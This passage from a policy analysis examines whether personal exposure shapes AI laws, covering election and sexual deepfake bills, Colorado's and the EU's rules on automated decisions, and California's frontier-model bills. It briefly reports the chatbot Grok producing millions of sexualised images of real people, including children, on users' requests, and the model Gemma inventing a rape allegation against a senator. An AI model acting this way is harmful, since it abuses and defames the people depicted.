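Self-interest can therefore lead a politician to support or oppose a ban on election deepfakes. Suppose a candidate expects to lose 2 points of support to an opponent's deepfake and gain 3 points by making one. A ban that both sides obey would leave this candidate a point worse off. If the numbers were reversed, the candidate would be a point better off. Strict laws should draw support from politicians who are vulnerable to deepfakes and reluctant to use them, and resistance from those eager to use them.

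Labels are an attractive compromise for politicians who are unsure which group they belong to, because labelling rules still let them run AI-generated ads. This may help explain why only four states have full bans, although free speech law also favours labels.

The party gap in spending suggests that Republicans have more to lose from restrictions, and the parties in Congress seem to have divided accordingly. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they retook Congress. They could not attempt this before January 2027.

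The states don't fit this pattern, because Republican legislatures in Texas, Florida, Alabama and Tennessee have also passed deepfake laws. Public Citizen found support from both parties in every state that had passed such a law. Many of these votes came before Republican campaigns began spending heavily on AI, so future votes may be less bipartisan. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, has already joined Kohls in a lawsuit against the state's ban, because she would rather be free to share deepfakes of politicians than have the law protect her from them.

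### Self-protection, voters or low cost?

The best explanation for how widely election deepfake laws have spread is that they are easy to pass. They need little public money, have few organised opponents and usually require campaigns only to add a label for a few weeks or months. This explains why states with very different politics passed similar laws, and why they kept doing so after judges had blocked several. It doesn't explain why legislators chose deepfakes over other subjects that are easy to legislate on, or why they wrote the laws as they did.

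Election deepfake laws have an advantage that few others have, because every legislator runs for office and can imagine being faked. Self-protection is also the most natural explanation for provisions that don't cover flattering fakes or that let candidates, but not voters, sue. But if self-protection were the main reason for these laws, we would expect many sponsors to have been victims, more laws to ban deepfakes than to require labels, and Congress to have acted.

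Many legislators were probably sincerely concerned about voters, and that concern explains some provisions that self-protection does not. AB 2839, for example, also covered fakes of election officials, voting machines and ballots, which don't threaten a candidate's reputation. But concern for voters alone, like low cost, doesn't explain why fakes that make a candidate look good were exempt.

Most likely, legislators passed these laws because they were popular and easy to enact, and their perspective as candidates influenced whom the laws protect. If so, self-interest played a much smaller role than predicted.

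## Sexual deepfake and likeness laws

Sexual deepfake laws protect anyone with a photograph online, and most victims are private citizens, including many schoolgirls. Election deepfake laws protect every legislator who runs for office, but only a few legislators are known to have been victims of sexual deepfakes. If personal exposure influences legislators, those few should behave differently from their colleagues. Likeness laws are broader, giving people control over realistic imitations of their voice or appearance, whether sexual or not. Performers are their strongest supporters.

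### Who the victims are

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank that studies disinformation, built a search engine to look for sexual deepfakes of members of the 2023–24 Congress on 11 well-known deepfake websites. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), it searched for first and last names, abbreviations and nicknames. The researchers found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women.

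That is nearly one in six of the women in Congress, but only one of its 386 men. American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* puts the women's risk at 70 times the men's. The ratio is imprecise, since finding one more targeted man would have halved it, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Party and home state made no difference, but younger members were more likely to be targets.

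The number of mentions doesn't reliably show how much material exists. One video posted on five sites could produce five mentions, and the search missed anything people shared in private messages. The count also doesn't show how many of the 26 members knew about the images before the researchers told them, which matters because legislators can't act on a fake they have never heard of.

After the researchers alerted the members of Congress, all or nearly all of the images of many of them disappeared from the sites. The American Sunlight Project doubts that women without a member's resources would get such a quick response. If it is right, members have less to gain personally than other victims from a law that forces websites to remove these images.

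In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz reports preliminary results from a similar search of two dozen websites for about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. Dozens appeared, and being a woman was by far the strongest predictor. Age made little difference this time. Legislators were less likely to appear in countries that explicitly ban this abuse, which Shultz takes as a sign that bans deter it. If that is right, women in parliament have a personal reason to want a ban. But eight countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how closely the sites' users follow each country's politics.

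### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Teenage victims had more to do with Congress's one law on deepfakes than politicians did. In October 2023 a classmate at a Texas high school made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, then 14, and several of her friends, and shared them on Snapchat. The images stayed up for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Also in October 2023, Francesca Mani, then 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey school had made fake nudes of girls there. Both girls campaigned for the bill that Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024.

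The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Social media companies must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). The law gives politicians no special protection. Its criminal provisions on images of adults exclude anything that is a matter of public concern, which could make them slightly less useful to a politician than to a private citizen.

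Cruz first tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in 2024, but Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The Senate passed it that December, too late for the House to act, and passed it again in February 2025. The House then approved it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 11 months after Cruz introduced it.

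Neither sponsor had publicly said they were a victim of a sexual deepfake. Cruz had two teenage daughters, so he may have feared for his own family, as the fathers who voted on the draft did. But his office had dealt directly with a constituent whose daughter was a victim, which is enough to explain his interest.

Trump was more open about self-interest. In his March 2025 address to Congress, he said he would use the bill for himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was. He may have been joking, and the law doesn't cover insults or ordinary political deepfakes. His wife, Melania, probably did more to help the bill pass. She campaigned for it publicly, which gave Republicans in both chambers a good reason to pass it quickly.

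### The DEFIANCE Act

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the DEFIANCE Act in the House, has herself been a target of sexual deepfakes. She spoke about this at a press conference in January 2026, where she also said that she is a survivor of sexual assault and that these images bring the trauma back. She calls the bill's supporters "a coalition of survivors" as well as of legislators in a transcript from her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026).

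But Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley had already introduced the bill on 30 January 2024. A summary from Durbin's office, *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, gives the example of fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that had spread across social media in January. By her own account, Ocasio-Cortez came across a sexual deepfake of herself in late February. She introduced the House version on 7 March, according to her office's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024). Her experience therefore can't explain why the bill existed, though it may explain why she became its best-known champion.

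The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, founded by a victim outside Congress, had earlier worked with the senators on the draft of the DEFIANCE Act (Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024)). Its founder, Omny Miranda Martone, has described repeated attacks by the same person and the further trauma of finding no way to seek justice (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *ICYMI* (2024)).

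The bill would also let victims sue people who seek out sexual deepfakes. According to Semblen, damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue. Labelling an image as fake would not be a defence. Courts could let victims sue under a pseudonym, which would help anyone who finds the abuse too humiliating to discuss in public, including politicians.

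Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis blocked the DEFIANCE Act in June 2024, arguing that it was too broad and could expose platforms to a flood of lawsuits even if they were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. The Senate passed it the next month, but the House never voted on it. When Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, the DEFIANCE Act seemed to be next. Axios (2025) reported that advocates thought it was on a "gliding path".

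The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026, without objection. Users had been flooding X with sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, and Bloomberg Government describes the vote as a response to the uproar. The uproar explains the timing better than Ocasio-Cortez's experience does, because she had seen a sexual deepfake of herself almost two years earlier.

The House had still not voted on the bill by 2 December 2026. Wheeler relays, in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*, a July report by Politico that Republicans were reluctant to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory. A presidential primary poll that month put her narrowly first among New Hampshire Democrats, with 22%. DeFrank (2026) reports in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* that she made the same complaint about Republicans. She has blamed Jim Jordan, the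 Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he supported the bill but was unsure where it stood in committee.

These accounts come mostly from people who want the bill to pass, some of them anonymous. Republicans also controlled the House in 2024, when it let the earlier version die, and a presidential run by Ocasio-Cortez was a more distant prospect then. So her ambitions are unlikely to be the only obstacle. Still, if the reports are even partly right, the bill has lost support where it most needed it because a prominent victim leads it. Fame makes politicians more attractive targets for deepfakes and also gives their opponents a reason to deny them a success.

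When Paris Hilton pressed for a House vote in November, she said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). That is almost three times the number of mentions the American Sunlight Project found for 26 members of Congress combined, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

### The NO FAKES Act

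The NO FAKES Act would give everyone an intellectual property right to their own voice and visual likeness, so it would cover a cloned singing voice and a fake speech as well as a fake nude. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes or face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The bill would also ban products designed mainly to make such deepfakes. It exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets people challenge removals they think are mistaken, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

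AI has misrepresented two of the main sponsors of the NO FAKES Act. Klobuchar used the fake jeans video of 2025 to argue for the bill in The New York Times. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google in October 2025 that its AI model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. The bill would not have covered that allegation, because it was false text rather than a deepfake.

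Both senators had backed the first draft of the bill in October 2023, about two years before these incidents, so exposure did not make them sponsors, though it may have made them work harder. The bill advanced after the incidents. It had failed in 2024 and 2025, but its sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June. That progress may also reflect the revisions and the additional industry support the sponsors had won. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* says these changes might give the bill its best chance yet.

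Performers and record companies are the more obvious force behind the NO FAKES Act. More than 16,000 people signed an open letter supporting it from SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters. Blackburn and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, met more than 20 artists to discuss this bill and another on AI and creative work (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*). The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, thanked the sponsors by name in MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026).

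The bill's text reflects these interests. Like a 2024 Tennessee law, it contains a provision meant to protect record labels that have contracts with artists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that performers could lose control of their likenesses by licensing them to labels or studios, as Complete Music Update (2026) reports. Politicians writing a bill mainly to protect themselves would not need a clause about recording contracts. The clause fits Olson's theory better, because a fairly small, well-organised industry has a lot to lose from cloned voices. Blackburn represents a state with a large music industry and was running for governor, so she also had an electoral reason to protect the industry.

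The sponsors also spoke mostly about harm to other people. At a Senate hearing on the bill, senators emphasised the danger to artists' livelihoods and the abuse of children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Senator Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, promised protection "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Such language helps senators politically whatever their motives, so it is only weak evidence against self-interest.

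Coons called the committee's vote unanimous, but it was a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Senators Cruz, Alex Padilla, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Cruz had led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but he questioned whether this bill protected parody well enough. The two positions are compatible, because a law on intimate images rarely threatens political satire, while a right to control any imitation of one's voice or face might. In the technology industry, TikTok and YouTube support the bill, but the trade group NetChoice argues that it would lead platforms to take down lawful content.

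The NO FAKES Act could also weaken other AI rules by helping to win votes for preempting state laws. In June 2026, Blackburn's spokesperson told Roll Call that the senator was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the bill and child safety measures with preemption of some state AI laws. The effect on diffuse harms or future risks would depend on which state laws the package displaced, and the spokesperson described the preemption as limited to certain subjects.

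### Campaigns in New Zealand and Northern Ireland

Laura McClure, a New Zealand MP for the ACT party, took up the subject of sexual deepfakes without having been a victim of one. On 14 May 2025, after hearing from parents and schools about fakes of teenagers, she held up a nude image of herself in parliament and explained that it was a fake. She had made it in less than five minutes to show how easily anyone could do the same to somebody else.

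McClure's case supports the information mechanism, because she learned about a harm from people who had suffered it and then demonstrated it on herself. Her bill would extend New Zealand's existing offences on intimate recordings to fabricated or altered images. Worldwide attention to her image did not put the bill on parliament's agenda. Bills from MPs outside the government usually have to wait to be drawn in a lottery, and hers was drawn in October 2025. It had not become law by the end of that year.

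Cara Hunter's case was much more serious. In April 2022, weeks before the Northern Ireland Assembly election, a fake pornographic video of her spread on WhatsApp. Hunter, a member of the Social Democratic and Labour Party, kept her seat by 14 votes. The video was both a sexual and a political deepfake, since it could easily have cost her the election. It also spread in private messages, which a search of deepfake websites would miss.

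Hunter spoke publicly about the video and campaigned for a change in the law, whereas many politicians withdraw after abuse. Northern Ireland's justice department consulted on new offences in 2025, but no specific law on sexual deepfakes had passed there by the end of the year. By then, the UK Parliament had made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in England and Wales and had passed a law against creating them. So Hunter's experience did not put Northern Ireland ahead of its neighbours, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because a political boycott kept the Assembly from working normally for almost two years after her election.

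### Sponsorship, speed and passage

For the three federal measures, the time since the first version and the progress made do not follow the sponsors' exposure.

| Measure | Exposure of the main sponsors | Time from first version | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | None publicly known at the start | 11 months | Law |
| DEFIANCE Act | House leader is a victim; none publicly known for the first Senate sponsors | 34 months so far | Passed the Senate twice |
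| NO FAKES Act | None publicly known at the start; AI later misrepresented two sponsors | About 38 months so far | Passed a Senate committee |

Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, and it was not the bill led by a publicly known victim. Three bills are too few to show that a sponsor's exposure to the harm slows legislation, and these three differ in other ways. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had the first lady's support and a Republican sponsor when Republicans controlled both chambers. The DEFIANCE Act was a Democrat's bill that needed Republican House leaders to schedule it. A sponsor's power and party seem to matter much more for passage than whether the sponsor has been a victim.

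Bills seem to move faster after scandals and when the victims are sympathetic. The first DEFIANCE bill followed the Taylor Swift images, and the Senate passed the bill for the second time after the flood of images on X. Policymakers' experience could still help a bill at such moments, because a victim in Congress can explain the harm to colleagues in private and keep raising it after news coverage fades. Ocasio-Cortez has done this since 2024. Berry and Mani showed that victims outside Congress can do much of this too.

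Exposure probably has more influence on who takes up the issue. Five of the nine House members who sponsored the DEFIANCE Act in March 2024 were women, at a time when women held about 29% of the seats. A random group of nine House members would include at least five women about 9% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. The women may have acted because they had been targets, feared becoming targets or identified with other women. The Democratic Women's Caucus endorsed the bill that same month, which fits all three explanations.

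A better test would compare the 25 women in the American Sunlight Project's count with the other women in Congress, who share most of the same fears and loyalties. Outsiders can't do this because the project has withheld the names to avoid sending people looking for the images, but it could publish how many women in each group cosponsored the DEFIANCE Act. Only a large difference would be convincing, because if 30% of the roughly 125 women who weren't in the count had cosponsored the bill, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

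## Rules on automated decisions in Colorado and the European Union

In 2024, Colorado and the European Union both adopted broad laws covering software that helps companies and governments decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat or a public benefit. Both revised their laws in 2026, before the main duties had taken effect. Lawmakers who respond mainly to harms that they or visible victims have felt would be expected to neglect such software, because the people it harms may not know it. A job applicant whom biased software marks down usually knows only that no interview followed, whereas a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows that somebody has wronged her and can tell a legislator what happened.

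### How a biased screening tool escapes notice

Suppose employers across a state use the same tool to screen 20,000 equally qualified applicants, half of them under 50 and half over. If the tool selects 20% of the younger group for interviews but only 17% of the older group, 300 fewer older applicants than younger ones get an interview.

The tool rejects 8,300 older applicants, and 8,000 of them would have been rejected even at the younger group's rate. The other 300 lost an interview to the bias, but none of them can tell, because a rejected older applicant has only about a 4% chance (300 ÷ 8,300) of being one of the 300.

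A single employer would also struggle to see the problem. With 200 applicants in each group, it would interview about 40 younger people and 34 older ones, and chance often produces a gap of six. Across all 20,000 applicants, the gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But only someone with the combined records, including everyone's age, could calculate that.

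A law could expose the gap if it made companies compare outcomes between groups, but probably not if it only made them explain each rejection to the applicant.

Legislators may be among the people harmed by automated decisions. Software might have raised one member's insurance premium or turned down another's loan, but they would not know it had, so they would have no personal reason to act.

### Colorado's 2024 act

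Colorado's Senate Bill 205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those involved in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. According to The Hill, it required impact assessments and "reasonable care" to avoid algorithmic discrimination. *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from the business news site The Sum & Substance, describes the other duties. Developers had to document the risk of discrimination and tell the attorney general if they discovered a significant risk. Companies using the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy, review the systems every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision about them, and let them appeal.

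The main sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat who led the state Senate. He told colleagues that "at the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination", and he does not appear to have claimed any personal experience of it. The idea came from a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum organised, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez and Connecticut senator James Maroney wrote matching bills. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez went ahead alone. This sequence is much closer to Kingdon's account of specialists preparing a proposal than to a politician reacting to a harm.

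The Consumer Technology Association and others urged Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). TechNet, another industry group, won some amendments but said most of the industry's concerns remained. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few safeguards. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, with most Republicans opposed.

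Polis, a Democrat, had wanted a task force instead of a law. He signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", warning that its "complex compliance regime" could hold back innovation, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. He had been an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s, and this personal connection may have influenced policy by making him more alert to the costs for technology companies. But Connecticut's governor also objected to the matching bill there, which Polis's background can't explain.

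### How Colorado narrowed it

Colorado began to retreat from the law almost at once. On 24 May, organisations representing thousands of Colorado companies complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the final bill left most of their concerns unaddressed. On 13 June, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, the attorney general and Rodriguez promised in an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024) to revise the law. They wrote that local businesses had warned of "prohibitively high costs", job losses and difficulty raising capital. They proposed to narrow the definition of AI, spare small firms that only use other companies' software, and investigate problems afterwards instead of requiring disclosure in advance.

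Agreeing on the changes took nearly two years. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), though the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. A task force convened by Polis then spent six months on a compromise. Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court. A federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

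Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 189, four days later. Rodriguez was again a main sponsor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
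| Looking for bias | Impact assessments and annual reviews | Not required |
| Telling people | Notice that AI is making the decision, plus the main reasons for a bad outcome | Notice, plus a description of the software's role within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Challenging a decision | Right to correct data and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Right to correct data and to human review where "commercially reasonable" |
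| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that Colorado has repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms that it has also repealed the requirement for impact assessments. These provisions were the most likely to expose the gap in the hiring example. An older applicant will still learn that software helped to reject them and can ask a person to review the decision, but nobody has to check how the software treated older applicants as a group.

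Colorado doesn't expect to do much enforcement. The signed text of the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it will need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

Few organisations opposed the revision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing, of whom 12 supported the bill, 10 wanted to amend it, one was neutral and none opposed it. The supporters included the Colorado Technology Association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the state's hospitals. The state chamber of commerce, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union asked for amendments, though probably different ones. Civil rights groups may have liked the compromise or feared that a court would leave them with nothing.

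### How the EU's AI Act divides its attention

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and most face no special requirements. The act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

The high-risk list includes AI in employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and border management, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company that sells hiring software must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These steps could reveal a three-point gap before the software is used on any applicant.

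The chapter on high-risk systems makes up 44 of the act's 113 articles, while the original rules on deepfakes took up parts of one, Article 50. This difference is the reverse of what premise 4 predicts, although the number of articles is a crude measure of effort because several of the 44 only set up the bodies that inspect products.

Article 50 requires companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators to put a machine-readable mark on their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. The original act did not ban deepfakes of politicians or anyone else. In March 2026 the European Commission, which proposes and helps to enforce EU law, confirmed that the act did not ban even apps for generating child sexual abuse imagery, according to The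 Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act and make Europe more competitive. It became law in July 2026.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
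| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generators already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The 16-month delay for hiring software may exempt some tools for longer than 16 months. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that a model of high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A later start lets more tools qualify for this exemption. The amendments also reduce what companies must enter in a public database when they decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't really high-risk. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups,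 argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this will make such systems harder to track.

The omnibus could make hidden discrimination easier to find. The original act allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to check for bias. The omnibus extends this permission, under strict conditions, to companies that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI. An employer could then measure a gap between ethnic groups that it previously had no lawful way to detect, though the omnibus does not require anyone to check for bias.

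### The Grok scandal and its political victims

The ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes was added to the Commission's proposal because of the scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including one of a child every 41 seconds (Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*).

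Some of the victims were politicians. On 4 January somebody posted a photo of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, speaking in parliament, and users told Grok to put her in a bikini and then to make the picture more sexual (Prospect's *The misogynist world of Grok*, 2026). Sweden's prime minister called such images "a kind of sexualized violence" (CP24's *EU orders X to keep Grok documents for longer*, 2026). Jess Asato, a British MP, told Parliament that users had done the same to her, and she later sued xAI (The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images*). Britain is outside the EU, so Asato had no vote on the ban.

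Personal experience may have had some influence in the European Parliament. By 8 January Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member, was calling for a complete ban on "nudifiers". *Grok's AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), a press release from her political group, describes her as having experienced online harassment. A week later, 57 members from across the political spectrum asked the Commission for a ban (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026).

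France and Spain led the push among national governments. Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole omnibus unless it included the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The group does not include Sweden, whose deputy prime minister was the most prominent EU victim, or Italy, whose prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has complained about AI-generated images of herself (Euronews, 2026). Governments negotiate largely in private, so Sweden and Italy may also have pressed for the ban, but the reported leaders are not the countries we would expect from the prediction.

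The ban's wording also fits poorly with the idea that policymakers were protecting themselves. It covers systems designed to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, and systems that could foreseeably make such images and lack adequate safeguards. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so an ordinary bikini picture of Busch or Asato would probably still be legal. It doesn't cover ordinary political deepfakes either.

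The scandal was almost certainly large enough to produce the ban even if no politicians had been victims, especially since it involved children. The omnibus also gave the ban's supporters a bill that was already in progress. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that people saw the omnibus as a chance to close a gap in the law.

The ban on sexual deepfake tools did not cause the delay in protection against biased software, although the same law did both and so seems to illustrate premise 5. The Commission had proposed the delay more than a month before the scandal. The ban may have made the delay easier to vote for, but nobody can tell how the vote would have gone without it. Greens/EFA, a group of green parties, called the omnibus an attempt to weaken AI rules but still celebrated the ban as a win for women and children in *Nudifier ban*. In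 the final vote, 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

### Why lawmakers pulled back

Lack of personal exposure doesn't explain the reversals well. Colorado legislators were presumably no more exposed to biased software when they passed the 2024 act than when they replaced it. If lack of exposure prevented action, the first law should not have passed. Lack of exposure could still help explain why so few people defended that law, since no member could describe losing a job or a loan to an algorithm. Testing this would require a legislature whose members had discovered that they had been harmed this way, and none is publicly known.

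Federal pressure explains some of the timing of Colorado's retreat but not the decision itself, because Colorado's leaders had promised to narrow their law about 18 months before President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order and the court challenge probably made holding out riskier for the law's supporters, and may have discouraged other states. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Goodwin also lists the EU's agreement on a delay among the influences on Colorado, but the EU reached it on 7 May 2026, six days after legislators introduced the Colorado bill. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 could have had some effect. American federal pressure is a poor explanation for the EU's delay, for which the EU gave its own reasons.

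Compliance costs and industry opposition were present in both places and are hard to separate. Colorado's leaders knew about the costs mainly from companies, and the 2024 act never operated, so nobody could check whether the companies were right. Wilson's table would predict trouble for laws like these, yet industry lost the vote in 2024 and failed to get its amendments in 2025. It succeeded after the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor had all accepted that the law needed changing and a court had blocked it.

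The most likely explanation is therefore that lawmakers came to fear the cost of compliance, largely because organised companies kept raising it, and that nobody with equal influence argued the other side. A policymaker exposed to the harms of automated decisions might have argued it, but so might a well-funded civil rights campaign.

### The case for the revisions

The revisions may also have been good policy. In Colorado, a small firm that bought hiring software might have needed a risk-management programme for a product whose workings it couldn't inspect. It is unclear how much discrimination the paperwork would have prevented. The 2026 act largely keeps a rejected applicant's rights to an explanation, a correction and a human review, which the applicant can use straight away. Developers and users of the software remain liable under existing discrimination law. The act also voids contract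 terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, which gives each a reason to check its own part.

This argument has the same weakness as in the hiring example. A victim needs evidence to sue, and that evidence comes from group comparisons that the 2026 act no longer requires. Colorado could have exempted small firms and kept requiring impact assessments from developers, who are better placed to do them.

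The EU's case for delay is stronger in one respect. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to meet the high-risk duties, but those standards were late, and many member states were late in designating the authorities meant to enforce the rules. If the rules had started on time, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and some might have spent heavily on the wrong measures or withdrawn useful products.

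Late standards only partly explain the EU's delay. The Commission's draft would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that Parliament and the national governments removed this option to give companies certainty. The duties now won't apply to hiring software until December 2027, even if the standards are ready a year earlier. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish member who led the negotiations with McNamara, presented the delay to entrepreneurs as "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape, which suggests that competitiveness mattered as well as readiness.

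Later events should help separate these motives. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU delays again, the official explanation will no longer be convincing. Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought under the new act and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation. Those reports will not include how many applicants the software wrongly rejected, because the act doesn't require anyone to count them.

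## Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes from frontier models. Members of Congress proposed several more in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The feared catastrophes have had no victims so far, unlike biased hiring software, which has victims even if nobody can identify them. These laws are therefore hard to explain if lawmakers respond only to harm they have felt.

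### California's veto and second attempt

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. According to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, the bill would have made the state's biggest AI companies adopt security measures to protect the public. Newsom had signed California's two election deepfake laws 12 days earlier. His decisions seem to fit the prediction that regulation follows harms to policymakers, because a deepfake had angered him that summer and he had not experienced an AI catastrophe. But legislators, who have as much reason as Newsom to fear deepfakes, had passed all three bills, including the one on future risk.

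State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced Senate Bill 53 the next year. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The final texts of the two bills cover mostly the same companies but impose very different requirements on them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million | Models above the same number of calculations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
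| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off completely | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
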